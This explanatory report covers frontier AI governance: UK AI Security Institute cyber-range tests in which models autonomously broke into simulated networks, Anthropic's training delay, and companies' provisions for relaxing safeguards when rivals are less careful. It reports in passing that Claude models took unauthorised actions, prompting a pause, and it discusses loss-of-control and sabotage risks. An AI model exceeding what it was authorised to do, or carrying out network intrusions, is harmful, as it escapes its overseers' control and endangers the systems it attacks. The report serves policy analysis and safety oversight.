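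In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. GPT-5.5 then also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 when the institute tested it, and was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial systems.

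| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

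With only ten attempts per model, two equally capable models could easily differ by three successes by chance. Epoch AI found a clearer difference using about fifteen benchmarks, but its margins of error were wide. Mythos Preview could have been anywhere from 3 to 13 months ahead of the earlier trend, and GPT-5.5 from 1 to 5 months. The best estimate is that Anthropic was a few months ahead of OpenAI, but the data also fit a much smaller lead.

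The AI Security Institute concluded from Mythos Preview's success on The Last Ones that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test network had no security staff fighting back and lacked many common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

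Zero Energy, a harder range the institute later built, partly answers that question. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The earlier ranges had contained a weak path for the model to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the new network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

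OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the UK's hardest cyber test. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median time for a successful attack fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute that ran the test had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

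The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, and used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results therefore don't mean that someone with an ordinary OpenAI account could break into a real company. They are more relevant to what could happen if thieves stole the weights or a rival released a similar model without safeguards.

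The results also don't show whether OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, because the institute published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. It expects to test other companies' models later. But the results do show how quickly the threat was changing. In April the best model sometimes broke into a small, poorly defended network, and by November OpenAI had two models that reliably broke into a hardened one. Project Glasswing gave defenders time to prepare for models like Mythos Preview, but within eight months they faced the prospect of considerably stronger models.

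By then, OpenAI had taken on some of the first developer's burden. It had at first limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber features to trusted testers, and it gave both that model and GPT-6.2 Astra a "critical" cyber rating. Anthropic and OpenAI had now each restricted a model because of its hacking ability, so the practice no longer depended on one unusually cautious company.

### Anthropic's delay at the end of 2026

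In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had temporarily paused some training, along with cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, after Claude models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already said that it paused some model work over safety concerns (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lost customers.

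On 30 November Amodei announced a further delay in an essay that also set out principles for legislation. According to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security first. Pre-training is the long first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) also described a delay to training.

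Other news reports described a different step, a pause on releases. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also described a release pause. Anthropic could be doing both, but the commitments are separate, since a company can delay training and still release finished models, or pause releases and keep training new ones. The training delay is more definite because it has a minimum length and an expected end in January.

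The delay was also a different kind of precaution from the one Anthropic took with Mythos Preview. That model already existed, so thieves could have stolen it and Anthropic's staff could use it, while Glasswing partners used it to find flaws. A model that Anthropic hasn't started training can't be stolen or misused, but it can't help defenders either. Defenders gain from the delay only if they use the time to deal with existing models or the developer uses it to make the next one safer.

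Six weeks is a modest delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He argued for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hoped to formalise over time. Until it does, nothing outside the company obliges it to follow them.

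Amodei also explained how he expects one company's restraint to affect its competitors. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. An example could plausibly spread this way, but the evidence is his own recollection. He also acknowledged that a leading company has more influence over its competitors but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

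In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this tension was a serious problem. In his view, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices, and even its own practices are "woefully inadequate". If so, getting others to copy them does little to make up for a faster race. He also pointed out that, by Amodei's account, a company can influence its rivals from second place. He liked the hiring story, but worried that candidates might praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

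Nolan reported that the announcement came amid growing criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The company's shares rose on the news. This weakens the argument that investors would punish even a short delay, though it doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing.

OpenAI had also expressed support for pacing, but it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the same month Anthropic's delay began. Anthropic had earlier agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to Amodei, the White House has since advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

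## Which companies let themselves weaken safeguards when a rival has weaker ones?

At least six AI companies have reserved the right to consider a rival's weaker safeguards when they set their own. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, studied the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. They found competitor provisions at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These provisions make a developer's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and some people trust the company less as a result.

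OpenAI and Google DeepMind consider rivals when they choose safeguards, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider them earlier, when deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards. At those three companies, a rival's release can keep a new model below the capability threshold, so the company never adds the special safeguards and has no reduction to announce.

The table describes the versions in force in October 2025, apart from Anthropic's.

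| Company | Date of version | When rivals' models count | What the company compares | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | A rival has a model with a dangerous capability and lacks comparable safeguards | The two developers' safeguards, and the overall risk with and without a change | What counts as "comparable" or as a "meaningful" increase in risk |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | Capabilities and security | How similar the models must be, and how far security can fall |
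| Meta | February 2025 | Whenever Meta judges whether a model is critical | Whether a catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Whether a well-guarded rival model counts as an alternative |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Whenever Microsoft assesses a dangerous capability | Help beyond what is already available, including from open-weight models | How much extra help matters |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly whenever Amazon assesses weapons or cyber capabilities | Help beyond public research and existing tools | Whether "existing tools" include AI models |

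### OpenAI's conditions

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had no competitor provision. Under the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can respond when a rival develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A Critical capability creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

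- rigorously confirms that the rival has done this
- judges that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says it promises to stay more protective than its rival to avoid a race to the bottom. But how protective it has to be depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has no filters, almost any filter would keep OpenAI ahead, and the only real limit would be its own judgement about the overall risk. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would measure that risk or find out which safeguards a rival uses.

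OpenAI also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, makes this assessment. OpenAI doesn't apply the four conditions to this step or explain whether a higher baseline calls for lighter or heavier safeguards.

OpenAI decides whether a model meets its High threshold for biological weapons by asking how much the model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's later release therefore can't make OpenAI's model look less dangerous on that test, although it can affect the safeguards that follow.

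OpenAI may have changed these terms since. It wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model, and it has now rated two models Critical for cybersecurity.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind narrowed its provision in 2025. In February it said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept one on protecting model weights from theft, which lets it lower the recommended security level if a model's capabilities aren't meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. This makes most sense when the public models are open-weight, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a similar one. The provision doesn't require Google DeepMind to announce that it has lowered the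 level.

A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of a set of scenarios that could end in catastrophe, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. In the earlier example, nobody can attack a hospital's network without a highly capable model. If Meta had the only such model, that model would reach the threshold. If a rival then released an equally capable model without safeguards, attackers could use either one, so neither would be essential. Read literally, the test would then put both models below the threshold, even though the attack is possible only because such models exist.

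The first developer's model could therefore be critical when an identical later one is not. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. If Meta ignored rival models whose safeguards work, the test would be much stricter. Meta's decisions also matter to other companies, because a lightly guarded Meta model could become the one they use for comparison.

Microsoft considers how much help a model gives beyond the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon looks for material help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". If those tools include AI models, Amazon's baseline moves whenever a rival releases something better; otherwise it stays close to what was available before AI. Neither company describes lowering its safeguards because a rival has done so, so counting these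 passages as competitor provisions takes some interpretation.

### Anthropic's exception before 2026

Anthropic began with a very narrow exception. In September 2023, it said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. Even then, it would loosen them only in consultation with government authorities.

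In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover rivals that were merely careless. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

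This exception was in a footnote. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a binding promise to pause if necessary. This version was in force when Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

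### What Anthropic now promises on its own

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite, in February 2026. It revised the policy four times over the next five months, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

Since the rewrite, the policy has had two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever its rivals do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. The table summarises both sets from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

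| Dangerous capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced groups |
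| Sabotaging important work that people have entrusted to AI | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Run ambitious security projects, log critical development work, test the models' alignment and improve its search for jailbreaks | Make a strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, company insiders and the AI systems themselves |

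The gap between the two columns is small for known weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own. It is much larger for automated research, where Anthropic promises to do certain work but developers would have to show that the work has succeeded to meet the industry standard. Meeting that standard would probably require security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. In its earlier policy, Anthropic presented this level of security as its own future commitment.

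*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its competitors were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. It no longer needs an exception for careless rivals, because their carelessness doesn't change its existing commitments.

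Version 3 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill, it did more than its thresholds required.

### When competitors' behaviour changes Anthropic's obligations

In an appendix, Anthropic describes three situations in which its commitments depend on competitors. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which it defines by the threshold for automated AI research.

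Anthropic can meet that threshold in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, probably because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means two years' normal progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

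If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has done so or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The first developer's stricter duty therefore ends when a competitor catches up, even if that competitor is careless.

Under the next commitment, Anthropic will match or exceed its competitors' overall level of protection, and delay its own work if necessary. This applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk.

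If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything to do so. This commitment doesn't depend on a highly capable model.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is arguably the most likely situation. OpenAI's progress in 2026 makes it hard for Anthropic to have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Strong evidence that all the companies have contained the risk also seems unlikely, given their low grades for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index.

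The question became more pressing in November, when Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

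Anthropic can still pause when none of these commitments applies. It made this explicit in April 2026, so it didn't need to invoke the appendix to delay its next training run at the end of the year.

### Extra steps when Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers from its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. It must add more information if it judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the ground that other developers' models already pose unavoidable risks. It then has to explain:

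- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board, must also approve it. This makes it harder for managers to use a competitor's behaviour as an excuse without anyone else checking their reasoning. But the company decides whether marginal risk played a major role, and the policy has no test for that.

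### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Whether matching less careful rivals leaves the total risk unchanged is a separate question.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It said it had expected its capability thresholds to help build agreement about the risks, but found it hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't establish that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This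 uncertainty left the company with a weak case for asking others to act.

Government action was slower than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the strongest protections looked impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The company considered defining its future standards so they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

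According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also justified the rewrite partly by pointing to the incentives that thresholds create. If crossing a threshold forces a developer to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards, the developer has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't crossed it. Outsiders may then get a misleadingly reassuring picture of the risk.

Just before the rewrite, Anthropic had a lot of room for judgement in deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the existing threshold for automated research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make a case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.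 This doesn't show that the burden of the requirement influenced the earlier judgement. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and it published one without declaring the threshold crossed.

Anthropic's willingness to declare the new threshold met in November fits the argument about incentives, because doing so no longer threatened an automatic pause. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, where it had strong legal reasons not to mislead investors, so the new policy may not explain its willingness.

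### The dispute over version 3

Critics objected most strongly to the loss of the promise to pause. Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because under the old promise doing so would have done more damage to its reputation. A pause would also have been a convincing signal that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. A report in which the company admits to high risk but defends a release would probably get a weaker reaction.

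Some people also lost trust in Anthropic. They felt the company had let them think the promise was firmer than it was, and wondered whether it would keep its new commitments. The exception in the footnote is a partial defence, since the old promise was always conditional. But Anthropic had not corrected the common impression that the promise was binding.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to lower their own standards without adding anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed its most capable models. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

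The policy also relies heavily on Anthropic to judge itself. The company sets its own safety goals, grades its progress and decides what to remove from the public version of its Risk Reports. For example, Anthropic publicly said that its leading indicators pointed to AI progress accelerating by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted August 2026 report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

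Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If the promise stayed in the policy and Anthropic honoured it, the company could fall behind. If Anthropic used the exception instead, it would have a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred a company that admitted what it wouldn't do. They also valued the public list of safety goals and the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies responded.

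### Have companies used these provisions?

In their October 2025 survey, Williams and colleagues described no case of a company invoking a competitor provision. Anthropic doesn't appear to have used its old exception before replacing it, and the company kept its existing protections when it adopted version 3.0. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, had not yet arisen.

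OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so outsiders should be able to tell if it makes one. They can learn much less from a lack of announcements by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A rival's model could influence these companies' judgement that a new model falls below a threshold, and the public might see only the final judgement.

Anthropic's Risk Reports discuss marginal risk, but the parts of the argument that are easiest to check don't depend on it. The summary of the February 2026 *Risk Report* rated all four main risks as low or very low, and on that basis concluded that the company's work was worth the risk to society. Competition mattered mainly to the claimed benefits, one of which was keeping the company in a position to do useful things.

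The February report also assessed absolute risk, a term it used in an unusual sense to mean the danger there would be if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This measure leaves out the extra danger from rivals that are less careful than Anthropic.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) was glad that the August edition covered both absolute and marginal risk. The edition's argument about misaligned models relied on their limited ability to act covertly and on Anthropic's monitoring, not on weaker safeguards elsewhere. He found parts of that argument unconvincing and thought the Long-Term Benefit Trust should have used its power to request an outside review.

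He also expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless to change the threshold or find another way around it. If he is right, companies may rarely need to invoke a competitor provision, because they can rewrite the rule that would have required the safeguard.

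## Does matching a less careful rival leave the total risk unchanged?

Matching a less careful rival usually raises the total risk. It adds no misuse risk only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from having both. Accidents are different because they increase with the number of people who use unguarded models. Even when each developer is right that its own release adds very little risk, the total can still rise substantially.

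### The case for matching

Suppose someone has released an open-weight model that helps people attack hospital networks, and attackers know about it and can run it cheaply. A second developer has an equally capable model and must decide whether to add safeguards against misuse. If it does, attackers will use the open-weight model and the hospitals will be no safer. The safeguards will have cost money and annoyed legitimate customers, and the developer could have spent that money on repairing the hospitals' software.

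OpenAI reasoned partly in this way when it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than usual to what the model would add to existing technology, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after release. On most biological tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. But OpenAI also considered the danger from gpt-oss itself. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, and that version was still less capable overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold.

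We can see what the argument gets right by changing one assumption in the earlier two-developer example. A release still earns 10, safeguards cost 3, and a careful developer loses 2 in business to a careless rival. Before, each unguarded release did 8 units of harm. Now suppose attackers need only one unguarded model, so the total harm is 8 whether one or both developers release without safeguards.

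| Choice | Developer A earns | Developer B earns | Harm to outsiders | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 7 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| A careful, B careless | 5 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Both careless | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

If B is careless, society gets 12 when A is careless too and 9 when A is careful, because A's safeguards cost 3 and prevent nothing. The 2 in business that A loses by being careful doesn't change the total, because B gains it. But society gets 14 when both are careful, so the argument can excuse A for following B without excusing B for going first.

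The same reasoning can also keep both developers careless. If only one then restores its safeguards, the total falls from 12 to 9, so either developer can truthfully say that acting alone would make things worse. They would have to act together to get back to 14 and, as before, neither has a commercial reason to suggest it.

All this assumes that the second unguarded model does no extra harm. If the extra harm exceeds 3, the cost of the safeguards, matching makes society worse off.

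### What a company would have to know

Williams and colleagues say the company has to establish that the rival's model has reached the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the total risk. The safety frameworks they studied don't explain how companies would do any of this.

A company can easily overestimate a rival's model. Developers have trouble judging their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and they know less about anyone else's. They may have to rely on press releases and published test results, which can be exaggerated or based on tests that aren't comparable.

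Developers don't agree on what counts as dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared leading companies' cyber thresholds and found that OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model is expected to add. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

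A company can also underestimate a rival's safeguards. The rival may keep some of them secret for security reasons, and outsiders who test the model may not notice measures taken before release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Different methods can also give equally good protection. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

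Both mistakes make relaxing precautions look safer than it is, and a company under competitive pressure has a reason not to look for them. Also, if a company is 80% sure of its conclusion at each of the three steps, and the possible errors are independent, it has a 51% chance of being right about all three.

If A wrongly believes that B's model is unguarded and drops its own safeguards, there will be an unguarded model on the market. B can then correctly cite A's model as a reason to relax its own safeguards, which would make A's belief true.

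### When misuse would stay the same

Even if the company knew everything about its rival, it would still need to know how attackers will behave. In the hospital example, attacks rise from 17 to 20 a year when the first developer drops its safeguards too, because those safeguards were still stopping some attackers. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for attacks not to rise.

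Matching a less careful rival leaves the total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's riskier model. Some won't, and will try a famous model that refuses to help them. If its developer then drops the safeguards, they will succeed with the model they already use. A well-known developer therefore has less reason than an obscure one to assume that its safeguards are redundant.

They would also have to be able to switch easily. Williams and colleagues think switching is usually easy, but moving from a closed model to an open-weight one may take hardware and skill. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and retrain. This barrier may not last, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version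 for less skilled people to download.

Finally, attackers would have to gain nothing from using both models, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely. According to Claims Journal (2026), a hacker who used Claude to attack Mexican government systems turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems. Researchers said ChatGPT had helped, while OpenAI said its tools had refused requests that broke its rules.

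Attackers can gain a lot by combining models. Anterola and colleagues treat some cyberattacks as a chain of stages that must all succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose that, with one model, an attacker has a 50% chance of passing the first of two stages and a 10% chance of passing the second. With the other model, the chances are reversed. Either model alone gives the attacker a 5% chance of success, so a company comparing them would call them equally dangerous. An attacker who uses the better model at each stage has a 25% chance. In this case, removing the safeguards from the second model adds more risk than removing them from the first.

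### Accidents and loss of control

The argument for matching relies on attackers seeking out the least guarded model, but people who have accidents don't do this. Someone with a question about a medicine asks the chatbot they normally use, so a rival's lack of safeguards doesn't make that chatbot any less dangerous.

Suppose two companies have a million users each, and a model without safeguards gives one user in 10,000 seriously harmful medical advice each year. If one company drops its safeguards, about 100 people are harmed. If the other company follows, the number rises to about 200. Williams and colleagues expect the same pattern when chatbots assist suicide attempts or worsen users' mental health.

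They think the total risk is even less likely to stay the same when the danger is that developers lose control of an AI system. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%, which is almost double the risk from one model.

However, the chances may not be independent. The AI researcher David Krueger, who attacks the idea in *marginal risk is bs*, acknowledges that developers use similar technology. If both models are safe or unsafe for the same reason, they will tend to fail together, and in the extreme case the total risk stays at 1%. Other effects could push the total above 1.99%. Krueger notes that more developers means more competition, which might lead each to take bigger risks, and Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might help one another.

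Krueger compares careless AI developers to laboratories that work on dangerous viruses. If poor security gives one laboratory a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct isn't acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless. Over a year, one such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic, and two have a 21% chance between them. Biosecurity researchers sometimes argue that another laboratory adds little risk when several already work with the same virus, but Williams and colleagues point out that these laboratories are strictly regulated.

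### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A company uses a post-AI baseline when it asks how much risk it adds to a world containing its rival's model. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen examine what could go wrong if developers shift from the pre-AI baseline to the post-AI one.

The pre-AI baseline is fixed, so if a model makes possible an attack that nobody could have carried out in 2023, the attack counts against that model even when five others could also have helped. The post-AI baseline is defined by the riskiest models available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a riskier one, and the least careful developer sets it for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the companies with competitor provisions, acknowledges that an irresponsible release could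 shift the baseline for all of them.

A company can use both baselines in the same policy. The Forum reports that Anthropic's earlier policy used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was without safeguards, but allowed rivals' conduct to affect which safeguards the model needed.

Other industries also use moving baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a European transport principle under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That baseline tightens as the technology gets safer, whereas one set by the riskiest available AI model loosens when a riskier model is released. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

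A baseline could even include models that don't exist yet. Koessler and colleagues (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Two careful developers could then both abandon their safeguards because each expects the other to release a risky model, even though neither had planned to.

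Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. The last step matters because a developer can fully disclose its baseline and still add to a total risk that nobody is controlling.

### How small increases add up

The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a series of small increases that together become large. Suppose the risk starts at 100 and ten releases each raise it by 5% of its level just before that release.

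| Release | Total risk afterwards | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 128 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 163 | 5% | 63% |

If ten releases each raise the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, not 50%, because each increase builds on the earlier ones. A rule that allowed any release adding no more than 5% would approve all ten, while a rule that limited the total to 25% above the starting level would stop the fifth.

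Krueger points out that a company can also get round a limit on each release by making smaller releases more often, without slowing down, and that having more companies multiplies the effect. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. He suggests that a limit on how fast risk may increase would make more sense, though he hadn't seen anyone propose one.

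The gpt-oss release was a real but small step of this kind. Wallace and colleagues concluded that it might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models. That increase may well have been acceptable, but the next developer to make such a comparison could include gpt-oss among the existing models and so start from a slightly higher baseline.

Percentages can also hide how much harm is involved. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. A 63% increase in attacks adds about one a year if there were 2 before, and 315 if there were 500.

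Standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one company abandons a safeguard and several others follow at once to stay competitive. People would probably notice this more easily than a slow rise in risk, in which each decision looks reasonable by itself. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring how risk builds up across developers as an unsolved problem, so a slow rise could go undetected.

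### How release order changes the verdict

With a post-AI baseline, the verdict on a model can depend entirely on when its developer releases it. In the table where harm stays at 8, the first unguarded release adds 8 and the second adds nothing. Releasing the two models in the opposite order would reverse the verdicts without making either model more or less dangerous.

A reader who replied to Krueger's essay worked through a more extreme case, in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI to be built decides what happens to the world, and it has a 10% chance of being safe. With one developer, the chance of disaster is 72%. A second developer raises it by 14.4 percentage points, and a third adds only 2.88, bringing the total to 89.28%.

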